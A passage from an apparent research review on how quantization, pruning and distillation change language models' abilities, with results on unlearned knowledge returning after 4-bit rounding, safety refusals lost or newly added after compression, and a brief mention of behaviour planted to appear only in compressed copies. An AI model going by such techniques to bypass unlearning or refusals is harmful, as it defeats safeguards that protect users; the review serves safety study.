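| OLMo-3, 32 billion | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.68 | +0.38 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | +0.09 | −0.23 | +9.30 | +6.45 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | +0.33 | −0.67 | +18.46 | +16.10 |
| Muse, 30 billion | +1.58 | −0.11 | +11.14 | +8.36 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | +1.99 | +0.88 | +26.15 | +25.93 |

The collapse at 3 bits is partly due to the rounding method. When a whole row shares one scale, a single large weight can spoil the rounding of all the others, and a row can contain thousands. Cheng and colleagues gave smaller groups of weights their own scales, and the losses at 3 bits shrank as the groups got smaller. Lotfi and colleagues used groups of 128 weights together with AWQ, and a 14-billion-weight model lost only 4.0% of its accuracy on average at 3 bits.

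The disagreement about order may be smaller than it looks, because the two teams measured different things. Wang and Bagci checked whether an answer was right. Cheng and colleagues measured the probability of one particular wording, which can change even when the model's knowledge doesn't. Suppose a parent model usually begins with "The answer is" and gives the first word of a terse reference answer a probability of 0.1%. If damage from compression weakens that preference and the probability rises to 1%, the loss on that word falls by 2.3 nats with no gain in knowledge. Cheng and colleagues warn that a lower loss in question answering doesn't show better answers. In four pruned versions of OLMo-3 whose loss had fallen, the share of exactly correct answers did not rise.

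The tasks and methods differed too. Full mathematical solutions and computer programs are long answers, and Wang and Bagci also found no stable order for long answers. Cheng and colleagues mostly used simple rounding and deleted the smallest weights, while Wang and Bagci used methods that protect important weights. Short answers probably fail in a fairly predictable order and long ones probably don't. If so, a developer could forecast a compressed model's performance on short-answer questions but would have to test it directly on tasks that need long answers.

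The forecasts are rough even for short answers. After testing a compressed model on four tasks, Wang and Bagci could predict its accuracy on the other twelve with a typical error of 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 points when assuming that every ability declines equally. Their predictions may be accurate enough to choose between compression methods, but probably not to show that a dangerous ability has gone.

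### Knowledge and reasoning

Von Rad and colleagues found a different pattern, in which compression harms reasoning more than knowledge. Pruning half the weights of the 8-billion-weight Llama model with Wanda left it with 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score. Quantization to 4 bits did much less damage. Two models kept at least 99% of their knowledge scores and between 81% and 99% of their reasoning scores.

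Much of the pruned model's gap between knowledge and reasoning comes from the format of the tests. The knowledge tests were multiple choice, so a model could get some answers right by guessing, while most of the reasoning tests required a written answer. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the pruned Llama model's score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, about two-thirds of the original. Guessing alone earns 25%, and after subtracting that from both scores, the model kept 43%. On the school mathematics problems, where guessing earns almost nothing, it kept 25%. Correcting for guessing shrinks the gap from 41 percentage points to about 18. Wang and Bagci rechecked 13 published rankings of this kind and found that the gap shrank, vanished or reversed in nine of them when they corrected for guessing or compared answers of the same form.

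The 4-bit Llama model made with GPTQ scored the same as its parent on MMLU, but its score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. On easier school problems, it fell only from 76.8% to 71.6%. Both mathematics tests required written answers, so difficulty, rather than guessing, probably explains much of the difference between them. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) also reports larger losses on harder tasks, but it recommends 4-bit weights as effectively lossless for reasoning models if the rest of the calculation stays at 16 bits. Losses also vary between models. With GPTQ, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model lost only 1% of its reasoning score, compared with 19% for Llama.

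Older results for factual recall were worse. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) reports that pruned models did worse than the original models on factual questions even when only 30–35% of the weights were removed, and that 8-bit quantization reduced performance by about 8–10%. These losses seem inconsistent with the nearly perfect knowledge scores of von Rad and colleagues' 4-bit models. Wang and Bagci explain the difference by arguing that "knowledge" covers more than one ability. A model retains some facts firmly and others only weakly, and it can still recognize an answer in a list when it can no longer write that answer unaided.

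A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers, and a small error at any step can lead it to a wrong answer. Lotfi and colleagues tested five such models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, kept most of its accuracy when only its weights were quantized to 4 bits. At 3 bits with AWQ, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its reasoning grew from about 5,200 tokens per problem to 23,400.

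The parent made 72 errors on the 500 problems, and the 3-bit copy made 265. In 139 of those 265, the copy reached the right answer in its reasoning but then abandoned it. The copy differed most from its parent in how often it wrote words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and hardly at all in how it wrote the mathematics. Rounding had the most effect where the parent's probabilities were spread across several possible next words. That fits Wang and Bagci's finding that small leads are lost first.

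Lotfi and colleagues recovered some of the loss without retraining the model, by lowering the probability of 50 words and word fragments that signal hesitation. In the 3-bit copy, this cut the number of abandoned right answers by up to 58% and raised accuracy by up to 14.2%. Part of the ability that quantization seemed to have removed was therefore still there, but had become latent in the sense used in the previous section. A tester who ran the copy with ordinary settings would have underestimated what a determined user could get out of it.

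A label such as "4-bit" can also refer to parts of a model other than its weights. *STEPQuant* (2026) examines models that carry a running summary of the text so far, and quantizes that summary. With uniform 4-bit rounding, one model wrote more than 63,000 tokens per problem on two mathematics competitions and solved almost none of the problems. Most files for home use avoid this because they quantize only the weights.

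### What this implies for dangerous abilities

None of these experiments tested whether a compressed model could help build a weapon or break into a computer network, so what follows is an inference from other tasks.

Many dangerous projects require rare knowledge, such as an unusual laboratory technique or the quirks of an obscure piece of industrial software, and the ability to complete a long chain of steps that all have to work. Compression seems to damage both early. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes 50 steps in a row 61% of the time. If compression lowers the success rate per step to 98%, the completion rate falls to 36%. A short test would barely detect the loss of one percentage point per step, but that loss removes two-fifths of the successes. On this reasoning, compressed models should lose dangerous abilities sooner than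 their average scores suggest.

There are good reasons not to rely on this. At 4 bits, many larger models lose so little that the effect may not matter in practice. The user may also be able to supply what the model has lost. In one of Wang and Bagci's tasks, the model had to look up a code given in the prompt, and the rarity of the answer made almost no difference to whether the compressed model could still give it. A user who pastes in a technical manual doesn't need the model to have memorized it. Models can also correct mistakes when a program or a person checks each step. Many software flaws involve widely used programming languages, so finding them may require little rare knowledge.

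The inference is strongest for small models that are heavily pruned or quantized to 3 bits or fewer, and used alone on a subject where mistakes are hard to notice. It is weakest for a large 4-bit model used by someone with reference material and a way to check the results, which is probably the more worrying case.

### Models trained for low precision

Some models have no published full-precision version to compare with. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with most of their weights in a 4-bit format, and Moonshot AI did the same with Kimi K2 Thinking. Both developers used quantization-aware training in the later stages of training. At each step, the model produces its output with rounded weights, and training then adjusts a more precise copy of those weights.

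An outsider can't measure what quantization took away from such a model. Converting the 4-bit release to a 16-bit file only stores the same rounded numbers in a longer format. The developer may have more precise weights from an earlier stage, but those have had less training, so comparing them with the release would mix the effects of rounding and extra training.

The information argument doesn't apply when rounding is part of training either, because it holds only for models rounded after training. Here the model keeps learning from new data while its weights are rounded, so it can gain abilities that no earlier version had. Those abilities come from the training data, and the low precision only limits how well the model can store them.

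Models released with 4-bit weights are simpler to test in one respect, because the developer can test the same weights that people will download. Users can still prune these models or round the weights further, and the losses from doing so have to be measured against the 4-bit release, which serves as the parent.

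## Can a compressed model do things its parent did not do?

Quantization and pruning add almost no information to a model, but they could still expose an ability that the parent had and did not show. Several experiments seem to have found this. Some compressed models score higher than their parents, some recall material that developers had trained the parents to forget, and some answer requests that the parents refused. These results do not show whether the models gained a capability, because a change in what a model tends to do, or an answer that happens to suit the test better, can produce them too.

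### Higher scores from a smaller matrix

The best-known case is LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), a method that Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced. A model stores its weights in rectangular grids called matrices, and any matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. With a semicolon between rows, for example,

(3, 1; 1, 3) = (2, 2; 2, 2) + (1, −1; −1, 1)

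The first pattern on the right is twice as strong as the second. LASER takes one matrix, keeps its strongest patterns and discards the others. In this example, that would leave (2, 2; 2, 2). This can save space because every row of a simple pattern is a multiple of the same row. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, while ten patterns of that size can be stored as 20,000.

Sharma and colleagues tried many such cuts on each model with no further training, chose the one that scored best on a fifth of the questions, and tested it on the rest. GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model from 2021, nearly doubled its score on CounterFact, a set of factual questions such as what a person's mother tongue is. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 gained little on CounterFact but more on some other tasks.

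| Task | GPT-J before | GPT-J after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (CounterFact) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 50.2% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
| Gender from a short biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| Questions that combine facts (HotPotQA) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Reasoning about beliefs (BIG-Bench) | 37.1% | 38.3% | 44.8% | 63.4% |

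GPT-J's training text is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how often each fact appeared in it. The gains were largest for facts that appeared rarely. Before the cut, the model had often answered these questions with a word like "the" or "of". When the researchers kept only the weak patterns, it gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind. They concluded that the strong patterns held the correct answer, that the weak ones held competing answers which combined with it to produce a common word, and that discarding the weak patterns removed this interference. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a similar account, in which certain layers learn which words usually follow others, and these associations compete with the answer that the context supports.

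If this is right, GPT-J had already stored the facts. The small size of LASER's search also suggests this. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) describes LASER as choosing among 28 layers of GPT-J, two matrices in each layer and nine sizes of cut, or 504 options. That choice carries about 9 bits of information, less than it takes to specify two letters of the alphabet, so the answers to hundreds of factual questions can't have come from the search. LASER brought out a latent capability, and anyone with the parent model could have done the same.

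Some of the other gains look more like changed test results than new reasoning, and may not involve knowledge at all. On the reasoning task, GPT-J and a much smaller model, RoBERTa, both started at 37.1%, and the best modified version of GPT-J in Sreeram and colleagues' experiments reached 62.9%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if both models gave every question the same label and the cut made GPT-J give every question the opposite label. The result also depended on which examples guided the search. LASER reached 38.3% with the first fifth of the data and 62.6% with 100 random examples from that fifth. On the task of guessing gender from a biography, GPT-J's accuracy rose by 27 points while its loss got slightly worse, so the cut changed which label ranked first without improving the model's probabilities overall.

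Sreeram and colleagues found further gains by dividing each matrix into blocks and cutting the blocks separately. Their method improved GPT-J by an average of 10.1 points over eight tasks, compared with 8.2 for the original LASER. They found that 100 examples were usually enough to choose the cut, which they take as a sign that the method mostly adapts a model to the format of the questions. These results are only weak evidence that LASER's gains replicate. One of the four researchers had led the 2023 work, the figures for the unmodified models and for LASER match those from 2023 to the decimal, and the models were again GPT-J and RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. A variant in *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) scored 56.4% on 500 questions about common misconceptions, compared with 56.0% for LASER, a difference of two questions. It is still unclear whether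 current models, which have had far more training, would gain anything from LASER.

LASER is also weak evidence about what happens when someone shrinks a model to fit a laptop. It simplifies one matrix out of dozens, so the model hardly gets smaller, and it keeps the change only if the score goes up. Ordinary quantization changes nearly every matrix and keeps the result even if the score drops. In Wang and Bagci's experiments on ordinary compression, rare facts tended to disappear first, whereas LASER made the model better at recalling them.

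### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Developers sometimes want a model to forget part of its training data, such as private records or a copyrighted book. Retraining the model without that data would cost too much, so they use unlearning, a short extra round of training that makes the unwanted answers less likely. Most methods also train the model to keep the rest of its knowledge.

Quantization can undo unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then applied six unlearning methods. For the methods that protected other knowledge, they report that the models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. More careful quantization methods (GPTQ and AWQ) gave nearly the same results as plain rounding. Quantizing to 8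 bits restored little of the unwanted knowledge.

The percentages depend on which score is used as the denominator. In one example, a model's score for reproducing Harry Potter word for word rose from 13.0 to 75.6 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues call this a recovery to about 89%, which is relative to the original model's score after quantization (85.3). Dividing by the original's score before quantization (99.8) gives 76%. For the news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 13% to 54%. Those figures match the scores for word-for-word copying divided by the unquantized original's score. Dividing by the quantized original's score would give 92% instead of 54%.

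Zhang and colleagues trained a model that never saw the articles, which is a fairer comparison because some questions about the news can be answered without them. The table shows how closely the models' answers match the correct ones, with an average for the four methods that protected other knowledge.

| Model | Unwanted articles, full precision | Unwanted articles, 4 bits | Other articles, full precision | Other articles, 4 bits |
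|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Never saw the unwanted articles | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| After unlearning (average) | 34.7 | 51.5 | 32.3 | 47.6 |

At full precision, unlearning had removed about 95% of the advantage that the original model got from the articles. At 4 bits, about 84% of that advantage was back. The recovery is real and, on this measure, about as large as the headline figure. The models also did better on the articles they were supposed to remember, because unlearning had damaged that knowledge too.

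The main explanation is that rounding erases small edits. In the earlier example of a weight of 0.31 and a scale of 0.1, suppose unlearning changes the weight to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3, so the quantized weight is the same with or without the edit. At 8 bits, where the scale is about 0.0055, they round to different numbers and the edit survives. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that rounding divides the range of possible weights into buckets, and an edit that is small compared with a bucket often leaves the weight in its original bucket. If an edit is a tenth as wide as the bucket, about nine in ten weights don't change buckets. Unlearning edits tend to be small because larger ones would damage the rest of the model.

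Wang and colleagues offer a second explanation, arguing that forgetting holds only while the weights stay almost exactly where unlearning left them, so even a small disturbance brings the knowledge back. Both explanations could be true, but the first better accounts for the recovery of the other articles, since a return to the original weights would restore everything at once, while a random disturbance would be unlikely to repair knowledge.

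Later methods make forgetting survive quantization, but they also lower the model's scores on material it was meant to keep. Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger edits to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Wang and colleagues instead add simulated rounding to the most sensitive weights during unlearning and leave most layers alone. Across the same four methods, their approach reduces the average 4-bit score on unwanted articles from 51.5 to 31.2, slightly below that of a model that never saw them. It also reduces the score on other articles from 47.6 to 35.1, while the model that never saw the unwanted articles scores 46.5. The earlier fix does worse on both measures, scoring 33.6 on unwanted articles and 31.8 on others. Another approach is to distil the unlearned model into a fresh one, which has no old weights for rounding to restore.

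Here a compressed copy does outperform its immediate parent. But anyone can calculate the copy from the unlearned model's weights, so the knowledge must still have been in those weights, where unlearning had made it latent. A developer therefore can't treat the unlearned model's measured performance as an upper limit for every compressed version, though in these experiments the model's performance before unlearning is such a limit. The experiments used novels and news articles, and dangerous technical knowledge may behave differently, but the arithmetic of rounding is the same whatever the subject.

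A model's author can also plant behavior that appears only after someone compresses the model. The ability then comes from how the author trained the model, and ordinary tests of the uncompressed version may miss it.

### Lost refusals, and new ones

Early evidence suggested that moderate quantization left a model's behavior mostly intact. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three models with 13 billion weights each and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, toxicity and ethics. At 4 bits, the models scored as well as their parents. Quantizing them to 3 bits or pruning half their weights did more harm, and an ordinary exam did not reveal the harm at 3 bits.

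Some scores rose after compression, but a higher score does not necessarily mean a new ability. One pruned model improved by 39.7 points on avoiding stereotypes while its exam score fell by 21.0 points. It may have stopped agreeing with stereotypes because it could no longer follow the question. Hong and colleagues similarly argue that a model that appears to refuse, by giving none of the expected answers, may be confused rather than cautious.

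Human raters can tell these cases apart. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists judged the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1's answers to 1,067 questions that a safe model would often decline. They also judged a copy deliberately modified to remove its refusals.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Safe | Unsafe | Gibberish or repetition |
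|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 90.6% | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| 4 bits | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| 2 bits | 78.8% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| 16 bits, refusals removed | 58.7% | 37.0% | 1.5% |

The remaining answers were ambiguous. The difference between 16 and 4 bits is about four answers out of 1,067, so it could easily be chance. At 2 bits, unsafe answers nearly doubled, but the model also broke down much more often.

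The 4-bit version in the table used the QUIK method, and other methods did worse. To compare them, Kharinaev and colleagues used a language model as judge, which agreed with the human raters 92% of the time. It rated 93.1% of the original Llama's answers safe. At 4 bits, the figure was 93.3% with QUIK, 89.5% with AWQ and 84.4% with QUIP#. The ranking changed for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model, which lost less than two points with AWQ and more than eight with QUIK. Neither the number of bits nor the method is therefore a reliable guide to how a model will behave.

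They also gave the models a multiple-choice test of what safe behavior is, which doesn't depend on refusing anything. The original Llama and the copy without refusals both averaged 73.9%, while the two 2-bit versions scored 54.7% and 59.8%. Deliberately removing refusals changed what the model would do but not its average score for recognizing safe behavior, whereas extreme quantization also damaged that understanding.

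In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, before and after compression. At 4 bits, each model answered between 2 and 10 requests that its parent had refused. The range was 1 to 8 at 8 bits, and 2 to 14 after the smallest 20% of the weights were deleted. The researchers conclude that compression "systematically degrades guardrails."

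Their own figures don't quite support this. They also report how many requests changed outcome in either direction. Subtracting the lost refusals from that total gives the number of requests that only the compressed model refused.

| Model | 8 bits: lost / new refusals | 4 bits: lost / new refusals | 20% pruned: lost / new refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2 / 10 | 5 / 16 | 14 / 10 |
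| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5, 3.8 billion | 8 / 4 | 10 / 12 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 7 / 2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 6 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 4 / 7 |
| Total of 600 | 19 / 24 | 34 / 46 | 44 / 40 |

At 4 bits, the six models lost 34 refusals and gained 46, so they refused slightly more overall. Only the heavier pruning caused a net loss of refusals, and it was small. Compression made the models less consistent with their parents, but it did not consistently make them more compliant. Size offered little protection against these changes. The 8-billion-weight Llama changed less than the 1-billion-weight one, but the 2-billion-weight Gemma lost fewer refusals at 4 bits than the 7-billion-weight Mistral.

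Even these counts are rough. Li and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if its first 64 tokens contained an expression such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous". An answer that notes that burglary is illegal and then explains how to pick a lock would count as a refusal, and nonsense without any of these expressions would count as compliance. With 100 requests per model, a difference of two or three is also too small to mean much.

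None of the lost refusals in these experiments is evidence of a new capability. Li and colleagues give the example of a small Qwen model that declined to write a phishing email at 16 bits and wrote one at 4 bits. The model could already write emails, and rounding its weights changed its propensity to comply with the request.

### Changed answers behind a stable average

Averages can hide changes like these. Suppose a model gives 200 biased answers out of 1,000. After quantization, 100 of the biased answers become unbiased and 100 of the unbiased ones become biased. 20% of the model's answers are still biased, even though a fifth of them have changed.

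Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found this pattern after making five quantized versions of each of ten models and comparing 5.1 million answers on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Even where the average bias had not changed significantly, up to 21% of answers had switched between biased and unbiased. The 21% figure comes from free-text conversations rated by an automatic judge. On some free-text sets, only about 40 to 55% of the changes the judge reported were genuine, so the figures of 13 to 14% for two multiple-choice sets are more reliable.

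Quantization mostly changed answers the parent had been unsure about, switching 10 to 20% of high-uncertainty answers and usually less than 2% of low-uncertainty ones. When the researchers trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers switched, which suggests that uncertainty is part of the cause. This pattern also fits Wang and Bagci's finding that compression first reverses answers with a small lead. Refusals may well work the same way. If a model only narrowly refuses or answers a request, a small change can easily reverse its decision, which would explain why Li and colleagues saw both refusals turn into answers and answers turn into refusals.

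The changes varied by social group. On one set of questions, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model gave 10.3% fewer biased answers about short people and 7% more about men. Averaging across groups would hide most of this variation. Larger models were not consistently more stable, but 8-bit rounding significantly changed only about 2% of the average bias scores, compared with 9 to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

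These are also changes in propensity. A model that switches from "can't be determined" to a stereotype did not learn the stereotype from rounding. But a user who depends on the model's answers will notice only that they are different, and can't tell from an average score which answers changed.

### Who is affected by a lost refusal

When compression accidentally weakens a model's refusals, it adds almost no risk of deliberate misuse. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also download a copy without refusals or retrain the model until it complies. In Kharinaev and colleagues' test, the copy with its refusals removed gave unsafe answers 37.0% of the time, compared with 7.8% for the 4-bit copy, so quantizing a model is a poor way to make it comply.

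Ordinary users do not set out to remove a model's safeguards and may not know that anyone compressed it. They may include a teenager using a chatbot on a phone, or a small company that uses a downloaded model to answer customers on its website. If the model gives one of them dangerous medical advice that its parent would have declined to give, the existence of uncensored models elsewhere does not excuse the failure.

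How much harm this causes depends on the model and the method. With QUIK at 4 bits, the automatic judge found Llama as safe as before, while Mistral gave about 84 fewer safe answers per thousand. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so both models would give unsafe answers far less often in everyday use. But a user choosing a file to download could not tell which case applied, and testing the parent model would not reveal it either. Some researchers therefore want developers to test the version that people will run.

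## Does distillation give a small model abilities it did not have?

Distillation is more likely than quantization or pruning to create new abilities, because it trains the small model on new data. After distillation, a small model can solve competition problems that it previously failed in hundreds of attempts. Several experiments have tried to determine whether such a model has gained new abilities or only makes better use of those it already had.

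### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name and its classic form. They worked on images and speech, but the method carries over to language models. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

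T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and considers only three words.

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 95.2% | 69.6% |
| Sydney | 3 | 4.7% | 25.6% |
| purple | −2 | 0.03% | 4.8% |

Ordinary training text would teach the student only that the next word is "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities also show that "Sydney" is closer to correct than "purple", and a higher temperature makes these differences large enough to affect training.

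The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training reduces the loss

loss = T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + w × (−log q_correct)

The first term is smallest when the student's softened probabilities, q, match the teacher's, p. The second term gets smaller as the student's probability for the correct answer, computed at T = 1, rises, and it usually has a low weight, w. Raising the temperature weakens the first term's effect on the student by a factor of about T², so multiplying that term by T² keeps the two in balance. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

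Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. At first the student missed many of the 3s in the test, because it rated that digit as too unlikely across the board. Once the researchers had corrected a single number to fix this, it recognized 98.6% of them. The teacher had given some 2s and 8s a small probability of being a 3, and from those numbers the student had apparently learned what a 3 looks like. (They chose the correction using the test images, but one number can't describe the shape of a digit.)

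The student therefore gained an ability from its teacher that its training images alone could not have given it. A student may still learn something about a subject that has been removed from its training examples.

### Learning from written reasoning

Matching the teacher's probabilities requires access to them, and it is awkward when the teacher and student divide text into different tokens. Many developers instead train the student on text written by the teacher. They collect questions, have the teacher answer each one, often discard answers that a program can show to be wrong, and train the student to predict the rest. The student no longer learns which other tokens the teacher rated as likely, but a long worked solution shows it which token comes next at each of thousands of steps.

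The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The teacher, R1, is a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. DeepSeek then trained the students, six smaller Qwen and Llama models, on 800,000 examples produced with R1, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems each model got right in one attempt. AIME is a 30-problem American mathematics competition.

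| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
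| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at mathematics but did considerably worse than GPT-4o at science and programming. It kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH-500. On the science questions, where guessing earns 25%, it kept only about a fifth of the teacher's margin over guessing. A model this small can probably store few facts, however well it reasons. Difficulty matters too, since it kept only 36% of the teacher's score on the harder mathematics test. A very small model that has learned to reason may still offer limited help with dangerous projects if they depend on rare knowledge.

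DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model. After more than 10,000 training steps, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from R1.

### New answers or likelier ones

A student that outscores its parent in one attempt may only be producing answers that the parent produced rarely. To test this, Yue and colleagues compared the 7-billion-weight R1 student with its parent, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, using pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts). The student stayed clearly ahead at every k they tested, whereas the version trained by reinforcement learning lost its lead as k grew. They concluded that distillation had given the student ways of reasoning that the parent lacked.

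Their other measurements support the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely. In one training run, the model's success rate in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell. The parent model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. The parent assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones, although this check covered only two problems.

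*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens. A common form of reinforcement learning samples a small group of answers to each question, such as eight, and favors the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight tries. Training on easier questions also changes the same weights, which can make the rare solution even rarer. A distilled student doesn't have this problem, because the teacher supplies a solution whether or not the student could have found one.

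Some later results complicate the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing. When Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they trained it instead on correct answers from a version that had been through reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 74.2%. If that version were only giving the old answers more often, its answers should not have been so much better for training. They infer that reinforcement learning produced good solutions that the original model had not been producing. But it did not extend the range of problems the model could solve. With 256 attempts, the original solved 97.2% of the test problems and the trained version solved 97.0%.

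*Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) challenges the claim more directly. The team distilled R1's reasoning into a small Microsoft model, then applied reinforcement learning. They report that this second step raised pass@k on AIME 2024 by about another 7 points on average, or about two of the 30 problems. Yue and colleagues had also tested a distilled model after reinforcement learning, a programming model with 14 billion weights, and found the usual pattern, in which the lead from reinforcement learning disappears with more attempts. The two results conflict, and each team used a particular training recipe. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would extend what a model can solve. The evidence that distillation can extend it is stronger than the evidence for reinforcement learning.

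### Knowledge or method

A teacher's answers contain both facts and techniques and examples of a way of working, such as checking a result or trying another approach. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing three models with 1.5 billion weights each: the original Qwen mathematics model, the R1 student DeepSeek made from it, and a control they trained themselves.

To make the control, they had the original model answer 7,500 training questions 256 times each and discarded every question it never got right. They then trained it on up to four correct answers to each remaining question from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. The control's training data therefore had better solutions, but only to problems the original model could already solve.

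The control's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the original caught up when given enough attempts. The R1 student kept its lead, solving 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the original, which solved no more with 512. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge, and that a better way of reasoning alone only raises accuracy.

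Those percentages are 21 and 17 problems out of 30, a gap of four. Results on hard problems in MATH-500 support that difference. The original model had solved 18 of those problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. The control failed every attempt at seven of them, while the R1 student failed every attempt at two.

The explanation is less certain than the result. The control learned from at most 30,000 answers and the R1 student from 800,000, and their teachers and questions also differed. More practice, or practice on harder problems, might explain some of the difference in their results. Kim and colleagues also infer that R1's answers contained mathematics the student didn't know, but they don't identify any.

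In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) give more credit to the way of reasoning. They had R1 answer 920 old AIME problems once each and trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on the responses, including the roughly 15% that were wrong.

| Test | Original | Best of three models trained by reinforcement learning | Distilled on 920 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 16.8% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
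| AIME 2024, eight attempts | 46.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| AIME 2025, eight attempts | 27.9% | 53.4% | 74.7% |
| HMMT 2025 (another competition), eight attempts | 10.0% | 38.3% | 65.0% |

So few examples, some of them wrong, seem unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics. Hu and colleagues found that it had picked up R1's habit of writing words such as "wait" and "perhaps", changing its approach, and going back over earlier steps. When they blocked these words, the model expressed the same doubts in other ways, and its score fell but remained comparable. They take this to mean that it had learned more than R1's vocabulary.

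These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Kim and colleagues. Eight attempts are too few to tell whether an ability is latent or absent. The 920 answers may mostly have brought out mathematical ability that the 32-billion-weight model already had.

A smaller model may have fewer latent abilities for distillation to bring out. Xu and colleagues trained Microsoft's 3.8-billion-weight Phi-4-Mini separately on two small, carefully chosen collections of worked solutions. Its MATH-500 score fell from 71.8% to 57.8% with one and to 47.0% with the other. The model improved only after far more training. The full recipe drew on about 10 million answers, many written by R1, to 1.6 million questions, and its distillation stages used only answers that had passed a check.

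| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 10.0% | 71.8% | 36.9% |
| Distillation on the full collection | 30.0% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| Distillation on a selected, harder part | 43.3% | 89.3% | 48.3% |
| Training to prefer right answers over wrong ones | 50.0% | 93.6% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

Xu and colleagues also report a large rise in pass@k after distillation. The model they plotted had also been trained to prefer right answers, so the plot doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. The jump in single-attempt scores after the first two stages does come from distillation alone.

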